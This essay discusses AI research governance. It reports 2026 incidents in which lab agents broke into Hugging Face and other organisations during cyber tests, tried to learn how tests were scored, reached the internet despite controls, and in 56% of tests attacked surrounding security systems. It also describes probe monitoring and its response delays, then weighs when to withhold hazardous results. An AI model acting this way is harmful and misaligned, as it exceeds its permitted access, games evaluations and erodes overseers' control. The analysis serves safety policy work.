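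In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that AI agents working inside a lab could sabotage later AI research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade and coerce people into helping them. Tests just before release would not catch misbehavior during training or internal use. METR also objected to labs developing models in secret, because that exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. It wanted strong security measures long before deployment, as governments already require for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology. The warning was mostly a forecast in January 2025, but the part about models misbehaving inside the lab came true within eighteen months.

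### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also got into systems at other organisations.

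The attack was not part of the models' assigned tasks. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This resembles the cheating in the coding experiments on small models, but the agents were capable enough to break into a company.

OpenAI had some warning of the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public depends largely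 on OpenAI's account of May and June.

The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's own later tests suggest the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had better protection against its models when customers used them than when its own researchers did.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. They want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Because a test for dangerous abilities deliberately runs a dangerous version of the model, the test environment has to provide the protection that refusals normally would.

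OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restoring this work in stages under stricter controls. It also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

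Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models, one of them internal, broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests that went back to April. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta has also reported such an incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

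OpenAI's next publicly known escape happened during training, on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing OpenAI's own account, reports that a research model got limited access to the internet despite the new controls. The Press Trust of India reported that the agent used this access to query an outside chatbot, which is far less serious than breaking into a company. OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

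### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The known incidents of 2026 caused far less harm than that.

A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat without precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can do one of two things:

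- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a general goal

The framework attaches different requirements to each stage of a model's life. For cybersecurity they are:

| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level, then apply them |
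| Large-scale internal deployment | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model | The Critical safeguards, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Public release | All of the above, plus safeguards against malicious users | The Critical safeguards |

The requirements for models rated High differ by risk. A model rated High for AI self-improvement needs only security controls, even though it could speed up the research that produces more dangerous models.

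The framework seems not to have required safeguards against misalignment for the July tests. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and the internal model was comparable in scale. But at the High level, the framework required these safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and a security test probably doesn't count as that. OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

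AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version an improvement, partly because it covered misalignment during internal deployment. But it also called the framework "totally inadequate" for misalignment and said it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and OpenAI publicly discloses the change.

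### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the Critical column to GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

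Whether OpenAI followed its own policy depends on what "halt further development" means. The halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced the possible problem. But in 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It doesn't seem to have published that update first, so outsiders had no Critical standard to compare the new controls with. The policy slowed OpenAI down, but the company wrote the detailed requirements after it already had a model that needed them.

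The tests that led to the designation also carried some risk. On one internal benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, so the test may make that software safer. But an attacker who learned of the flaws before the maintainers fixed them could have used them too.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves well is encouraging but limited. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face breach and built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This shows that Astra is less inclined to cheat in a situation OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about the next model in training, and the September escape came less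 than three weeks later.

### Probes as alarms

OpenAI's new monitoring system makes the dispute over training on internals more pressing. Its first stage uses classifiers that read the model's activations at every token, which makes them effectively probes. When they flag something suspicious, slower and more capable automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers, so a lab that spends $100 million on that computation would pay roughly $20 million for monitoring.

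The probes therefore help detect attacks by a model during training. If a lab also trained the model against those probes or similar ones, it could lose both its earliest warning of such attacks and a test it planned to use before release. This is a better reason for caution than critics had in February, when Nanda thought nobody had shown that internals did anything important except detect misuse. But it doesn't show how much OpenAI's probes catch, or whether later stages would catch the same attacks without them.

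The alarm is also useful only if somebody acts on it quickly. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system flagging something. In the most urgent cases, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An attack could therefore continue for an hour after the system flagged it. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI had a control that could stop further output within 35 seconds of an order, though this doesn't help staff decide sooner whether to give the order.

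### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, instead of waiting until they have a model to release. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

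IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Several vetoes are better than one, but they protect less than they seem to. If three reviewers each miss a serious flaw half the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in eight. In practice they would read the same document, probably written by the team that wants to start the run, so they could easily miss the same flaw. They would also work for the company that profits from the model. An outside reviewer with a veto would help with both problems.

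OpenAI also wants labs to track where they use a model's output, such as in training data or in grading other models. If a lab later discovers that the model was misaligned, it can look for the effects and remove them. Without such records, a model could influence its successors even if the lab never released it.

Another guideline, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. This applies the idea of a held-out test to written reasoning, and the same logic would keep the probes used for monitoring out of the reward. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did, and for limits that block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested.

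The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says they don't apply to internal or external deployment. A model can leave training with a good safety case and then become riskier because of what the lab connects it to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, deals with this by treating research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, and its training environments no longer have live internet access. Containment is weaker in internal deployment, where employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

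OpenAI has since proposed shared rules for all labs. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December, describes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. Training on internals could make that check harder to pass, or easier to pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a lab would pass.

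### Laws on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Companies must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

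SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face would meet this definition.

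The law also leaves most of the decisions to the company. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer doesn't need permission to start a training run, and the law sets no technical standard for isolating a model during tests. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the likely cost of delaying a frontier model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", the risk that models it uses internally get around oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. EU law leaves a similar gap because it exempts research done before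 a system enters service. So in both California and the EU, companies wrote most of the strictest rules on frontier training runs themselves and can change them.

### A small experiment and a frontier run

Goodfire's hallucination experiment and OpenAI's July tests had very different direct risks, though both are called research. Goodfire used a small model whose weights Google had already published, so there was nothing new to steal, and the model had no realistic prospect of breaking into a company. The main worry about that experiment is what a frontier lab might later do with the method. In July, the danger came from the research itself, because OpenAI was running hundreds of highly capable agents with reduced safeguards.

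The risk of an experiment depends on what the model can do, what it can reach, which safeguards are off, and how quickly somebody can stop it. Size alone doesn't determine the risk. A small agent with access to a hospital's live records could do serious damage. Researchers could study the activations of a frontier model with little direct risk to anyone outside the lab if the model had no tools and its weights were kept secure. An ethics board or a lab manager can ask about all four factors before an experiment starts, whatever the training method.

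The incidents therefore support strict controls on frontier training and testing, including any frontier run that trains on a model's internals, but they give little reason to avoid studying that method in small models. Stopping Goodfire's experiment would not have prevented the July breach, which OpenAI described as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop.

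## When is it justified to withhold a result from publication?

Researchers who withhold a result still learn from it and can show it to the people best placed to act on it, so they lose less than if they had never done the work. But withholding reduces only the risks that come from publishing, not those that come from doing the work itself.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, in which case a researcher can publish the finding and leave out the data. It can also lie in the idea itself. Once a capable team knows that a fission bomb is possible, it can work out the details, so leaving them out only slows the team down.

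Information that is already public can become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to it, because an attacker has many options and wants to know which are the most promising. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also describes development hazards, where progress in a field gives people new capabilities that cause harm, whether or not those people have a particular enemy. The worry about training on internals is mostly about this kind of hazard.

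He thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information can do far more good than harm. When the danger comes from partial information, releasing more may be the remedy. He adds that exceptions to openness can weaken the norm of truthful reporting, which does harm beyond the loss of any one paper.

### Who gains more from the result?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose weighing how much a publication would help people who want to misuse the result against how much it would help people trying to prevent misuse.

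How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. A paper helps them most if it contains everything they need. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a detector is useful for evading it.

The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Within this zone, a new insight matters most to experts who narrowly missed it, code to people who couldn't write it themselves, and trained weights to people who can't afford the training.

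The same considerations apply to defenders, but for them it also matters whether a fix exists, how many people would work on one, and how easily it would spread.

Much depends on the fix, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 groups each want to carry out one attack. Five could discover the method themselves, 25 could use it after reading a paper, and 60 could use it if the paper came with working code. No fix exists yet, but publication would lead to one that blocks a share *f* of attacks.

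Without publication, five attacks succeed. With the paper published, 25(1 − *f*) succeed, where *f* is the fraction of attacks the fix blocks, so publishing reduces successful attacks only if the fix blocks more than 80% of them. If the code is published too, the fix has to block more than about 92%. A fix that works 95% of the time but reaches only 80% of the targets blocks 76% of attacks, so six would succeed after the paper, one more than without publication.

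If the researchers instead warned the defenders privately, and the defenders built the same fix, only about one attack would succeed. This is the best outcome in the example, but it requires the researchers to know who the defenders are and the defenders to keep the secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, even if another group will soon publish the same result. If four groups have the same dangerous result and each publishes it because the others probably will, each is right that its own choice makes little difference, but together they have released it. The chance that somebody else will do the work helps predict what one refusal would achieve, but it is a poor basis for a field's rules. The chance that attackers will discover the method themselves still matters.

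The framework covers only security, so it leaves out the ordinary benefits of publishing science, such as better medicine or public scrutiny of labs' work. These benefits could justify publishing a result that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### Why software is a misleading model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before they tell the public.

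Many of OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build a model like GPT-2 anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while the delay before disclosing a software flaw is often about one month.

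Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these norms depend on features of software that other fields may lack. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

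Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are also hard to change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix.

Automatic detection helps only partly. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. The paper found that after a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Critics fear something similar will happen to probes.

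Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this conclusion on a comparison of fields rather than measurements, so it justifies examining each risky result but not withholding them all by default. Some AI results also closely resemble software flaws, in that a known vendor can fix the problem.

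### Between full publication and silence

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide the choice about publication into what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that AI researchers rarely choose the most open option anyway, since few always publish a system that others can run.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* lists eight grades of availability for a research result, from the idea alone, through pseudocode and training data, to source code and a ready-made product. Each step generally reduces the skill an outsider needs to use the result. Omitting details therefore works best against people with little skill and least well against a team that needs only the idea.

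*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes a way to control AI agents through fake safety warnings, closely follows computer security practice on timing. The researchers notified the companies behind every model they tested, the vendors of four browser agents and two makers of detectors. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if a company is working on a fix. They published a defence in full immediately, but will share the complete attack templates only on request, after the embargo.

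*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also concerns attacks on AI agents, but its researchers released all their material except usernames and passwords. They had collected hidden instructions that people had planted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The instructions were already public, so attackers gained little from the release, while developers needed real examples to test their agents. The researchers also warned readers never to give the text to an agent that can take actions. This decision to release and the earlier decision to withhold both seem reasonable, because attackers already had this material but probably didn't have what was withheld.

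Deciding who gets access is most common in biology. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes structured access to software that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost all other biological data open. Governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

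Staged release, as with GPT-2, controls both what is published and when. It is useful only if someone is watching for harm between stages and is willing to halt further releases. It can't undo an earlier stage.

Every option except full publication limits who can build on the work. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that this could give a few wealthy research groups and countries disproportionate control over AI, and that labs could cite misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

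### Disguised toxins and computer worms

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues used AI to write alternative sequences for the toxin ricin. When they sent these to four DNA companies, virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read their paper at a workshop that October and advised them not to distribute it.

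The researchers waited two years before announcing the problem. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and others to test the screening software and write patches, and went public only after the patches were in wide use. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, then described the weakness and reported that the patches greatly improved detection.

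The paper doesn't give every reader the data and code. The researchers consulted governments and biosecurity organisations about what to release. Some wanted full openness so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted restraint. The researchers settled on structured access, run with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews the request. The system divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms.

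The rules also allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and to pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the programme running. Without such arrangements, a restriction could easily outlast its purpose because nobody would have the money or authority to lift it.

This case was unusually well suited to delay. The researchers knew who the main defenders were, and those companies could update their software before attackers read about the problem. But the delay also kept most scientists from checking the findings for two years and left any screening company outside the project without warning.

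The danger was also less immediate than the screening failures suggest. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins to test whether rewritten versions still work. They concluded that current AI tools can't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stays active and evades screening. This weakens the case for secrecy today, but the tools will probably improve.

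Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) faced a similar decision in June 2026 with *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper about a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. They released a preprint during peer review but left out parts of the method, including the structure of the agent's reasoning and the tools it could use. For each detail, they considered how much removing it would keep other researchers from understanding the threat. They had already consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies.

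They also planned to publish their test environment and to let vetted researchers request the worm's code. But the university was still setting up the request process when the preprint came out, so at first outside researchers could read the warning but had no established way to get the code they needed to check it. The protein researchers had their access system in place when they published.

Omitting the details doesn't keep the idea secret, since a skilled attacker can learn from the title alone that such a worm is possible. Guan and colleagues judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk. Their decision is easier to defend if anyone able to build the worm from the idea alone would have thought of it anyway, which seems likely but is hard to verify. Also, no small group of companies could have fixed the problem for everyone, so a private warning could have achieved much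 less than it did for DNA screening.

### A five-part template

In both cases, the researchers mostly had to invent their own procedure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a standard one. For each restriction, a review committee would complete and sign a template with five parts:

- the threat, meaning who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
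- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be
- which mitigations are feasible, such as redaction or controlled access
- the level of disclosure
- a date or condition for reviewing the restriction

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. A public log would record what kind of material the researchers withheld and when the committee would review the decision, so no restriction could be completely secret.

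Navaie's levels of disclosure are public release (L0), public release with redactions (L1), controlled access (L2), and delayed release (L3). L2 concerns who gets access and L3 concerns when, so the levels aren't really a single scale. *Voluntary Servitude* combines the two, with an embargo followed by access on request.

Navaie also separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. He points to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. An AI lab could likewise publish how it tested a method and what went wrong while keeping its training code private.

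The table applies the template to the protein research and to training on internals. The entries are illustrative and don't come from Navaie.

| Part | Protein sequences that evade screening | Training on internals |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider who orders DNA for a disguised toxin | A frontier lab that adopts the method to improve its product and loses a check on its model |
| Likely harm | Unlikely with current tools, but potentially severe | Unknown probability, and potentially severe if a deceptive model goes into wide use |
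| Mitigation | Patch the screening software, then restrict the sequences and code | Redaction and controlled access achieve little, but published tests of which probes still work could help |
| Disclosure | L3 until the patches are in use, then L0 for the finding and L2 for the sequences and code | L0 for the method, the code and any damage found |
| Review | When screening improves, or when design tools do | Before releasing anything that a lab couldn't easily reproduce |

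Applying the template to the protein research leads to roughly what the researchers did. Many people who might misuse the sequences couldn't produce them themselves, so withholding them provides some protection. The people who run the screening can still get them.

Withholding results about training on a model's internals would only delay a lab that can rediscover the method, and it would hide any evidence that the method does harm.

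A lab is also more likely to rediscover the benefit than the damage. If the method reduces cheating, the lab will see this in its ordinary results, but it will notice a broken probe only if somebody tests the probe. Suppose each of five labs has a 60% chance of finding the method, and 80% of those that find it use it without noticing the damage, while the rest notice and stop. If outside researchers keep their paper secret, an average of 2.4 labs end up with broken probes. If they publish the method and the damage together, all five labs learn about the method, but fewer end up with broken probes if less than 48% of them ignore the warning.

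These numbers are invented, and a lab under commercial pressure might well ignore a warning. But a good result published without tests of the lab's other probes is the kind of partial information that Bostrom thinks more information can fix. Researchers who report that training on internals reduced cheating should therefore also report which probes stopped working, and release enough for others to check. A very small pilot study by Navaie gives some reason to think such checks are already too rare. He coded ten alignment papers by himself and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim.

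Publication would help frontier labs less than it would help companies that can apply the method but not discover it. Smaller companies that adapt open models may be in this position. Their models are usually less capable, so the danger is smaller, but a researcher shouldn't ignore it.

The case for openness would also be weaker for a result that a frontier lab couldn't easily reproduce, such as a training recipe that took years to develop and made a model both more capable and harder to interpret. Withholding the recipe might usefully delay its adoption. The researchers could still report that the resulting model was hard to interpret.

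Navaie's template has no entry for the downsides of withholding a result. A committee could complete all five parts carefully and still suppress the best public evidence that a method is dangerous. His wider code partly addresses this by requiring researchers to report negative results, but a sixth part would be better. It could cover who needs the result to prevent harm, and whether they would get it without publication.

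### Should interpretability researchers keep their findings private?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, made a different case for withholding results in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research and considers it some of the best work that many people can do in small steps, but he worries that a better understanding of how models work will also help people build more capable ones.

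He therefore wants researchers to keep their work private once it could significantly advance the most capable models. He would like them to form a network across organisations, whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to make AI more capable. In 2023 he guessed the field was not yet close to such findings, but he expected it to reach them before it had learned enough to make AI safe.

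Soares grants that researchers make slower progress when they share less, and that closing the field would hinder its growth, which he considers important. He accepts that open publication could in principle bring dangerous AI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, though he suspects it doesn't in practice. He thinks anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with research that directly aims to make AI more capable, and he leaves researchers to weigh the trade-off themselves.

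One commenter replied that Soares underestimates these drawbacks because he imagines interpretability as a search for a few big insights. If interpretability research is more like building a software tool, it improves when thousands of people use the tool, complain about it and fix small problems. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers kept quiet, the most advanced systems would increasingly come from people who think AI will be safe without special effort.

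Soares's argument applies to training on internals if the method makes models more capable, as it arguably did when Goodfire used it to reduce hallucinations. It applies much less to the finding that the method breaks probes, because that finding gives nobody a better model. Researchers could try to follow his advice by sharing the method within his proposed network and publishing only the warning that it breaks probes. But a convincing warning has to describe the training in enough detail for others to repeat it, and a frontier lab would need little more than that to use the method.

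## Who decides what is withheld, and do restrictions hold?

Soares's network would work only if every member kept quiet, because any one of them could make a result public. The same is true across a field when several labs have the same result and each decides for itself whether to publish. The outcome then depends on the lab that most favors publishing.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every lab is honest, careful and concerned only with the common good. Suppose publishing a result is worth −1 to the world. Each lab's estimate is −1 plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lab publishes if its estimate is above zero, so it publishes by mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time.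 The chance that at least one of *N* labs publishes is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, or 58% for five labs and 82% for ten.

This calculation assumes that the labs' errors are independent. Real labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The last column below assumes that half the variance in each lab's error comes from a source common to all the labs.

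| Number of labs | Chance of a mistaken publication, independent errors | Chance if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each lab becomes just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the effect. They suggest, for example, that the labs could discuss the decision first, although the discussion might itself spread the dangerous information. Each lab could also assume that it is probably the most optimistic of the group, and so require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before it goes ahead. In one version of their model, each of four labs should publish only if its estimate is above 1. When the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that at least one lab publishes by mistake from about 50% to 9%.

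The labs could also vote on whether to publish. If five labs follow the majority, they publish the harmful result only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as "comply in action, defy in thought", since a lab that loses the vote can still believe it was right.

A vote limited to those able to publish overrepresents enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the skills to do it. The groups that could release an improved way of training on internals are mostly groups that chose to work on it, and critics who chose not to would have no vote. A vote also can't withhold the basic method, because Goodfire published it in February 2026.

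The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. A lab with many layers of approval can suppress too many good papers, much as a field with many labs publishes too many bad ones. Suppose three reviewers, with the same independent errors as before, must all approve a paper that is truly worth +1. At least one of them will wrongly object 40% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*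 uses their admission against them.

Under the second reply's test, the principle of conformity makes sense if nothing else already discourages publication. But commercial AI labs have a strong reason not to publish, because their papers help their competitors.

### From GPT-2 to DeepMind's embargo

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, an early attempt by one lab to set a more cautious norm. It published the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

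That outcome is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The delay didn't stop skilled outsiders from copying the model, and the two students at Brown released their version in August. But the delay did give other researchers several months to study the smaller versions before everyone had the largest one.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, went further and announced that its research would stay private by default. It would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The institute shared Soares's worry, and it also wanted its researchers to be able to think without considering at each step whether an idea was safe to share.

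No major leak became public, so the policy seems to have held. But the institute said in late 2020 that the research programme it had kept private had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't examine the work to learn why, and nobody can say whether outside criticism would have improved it. A small organisation whose members share the same worry can keep research secret more easily than a large company whose researchers build careers on publications.

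Google DeepMind is a company of the second kind. To stop competitors from benefiting from its research, the lab introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

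Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Under that arrangement, one mistaken objection can block good work. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the design Google researchers published in 2017.

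The most worrying claim in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* comes from researchers who said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the OpenAI research could be responsible if it described a security flaw that OpenAI hadn't fixed. But it is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding that one's own model is worse. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was changing its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

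These rules may have led DeepMind to lose some researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks where engineers work, found that DeepMind made almost half of the research and engineering hires it tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth in 2025–26. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But DeepMind's staff also blamed a shift towards products, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much of the decline the publication policy caused.

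### Safety secrets and trade secrets in 2026

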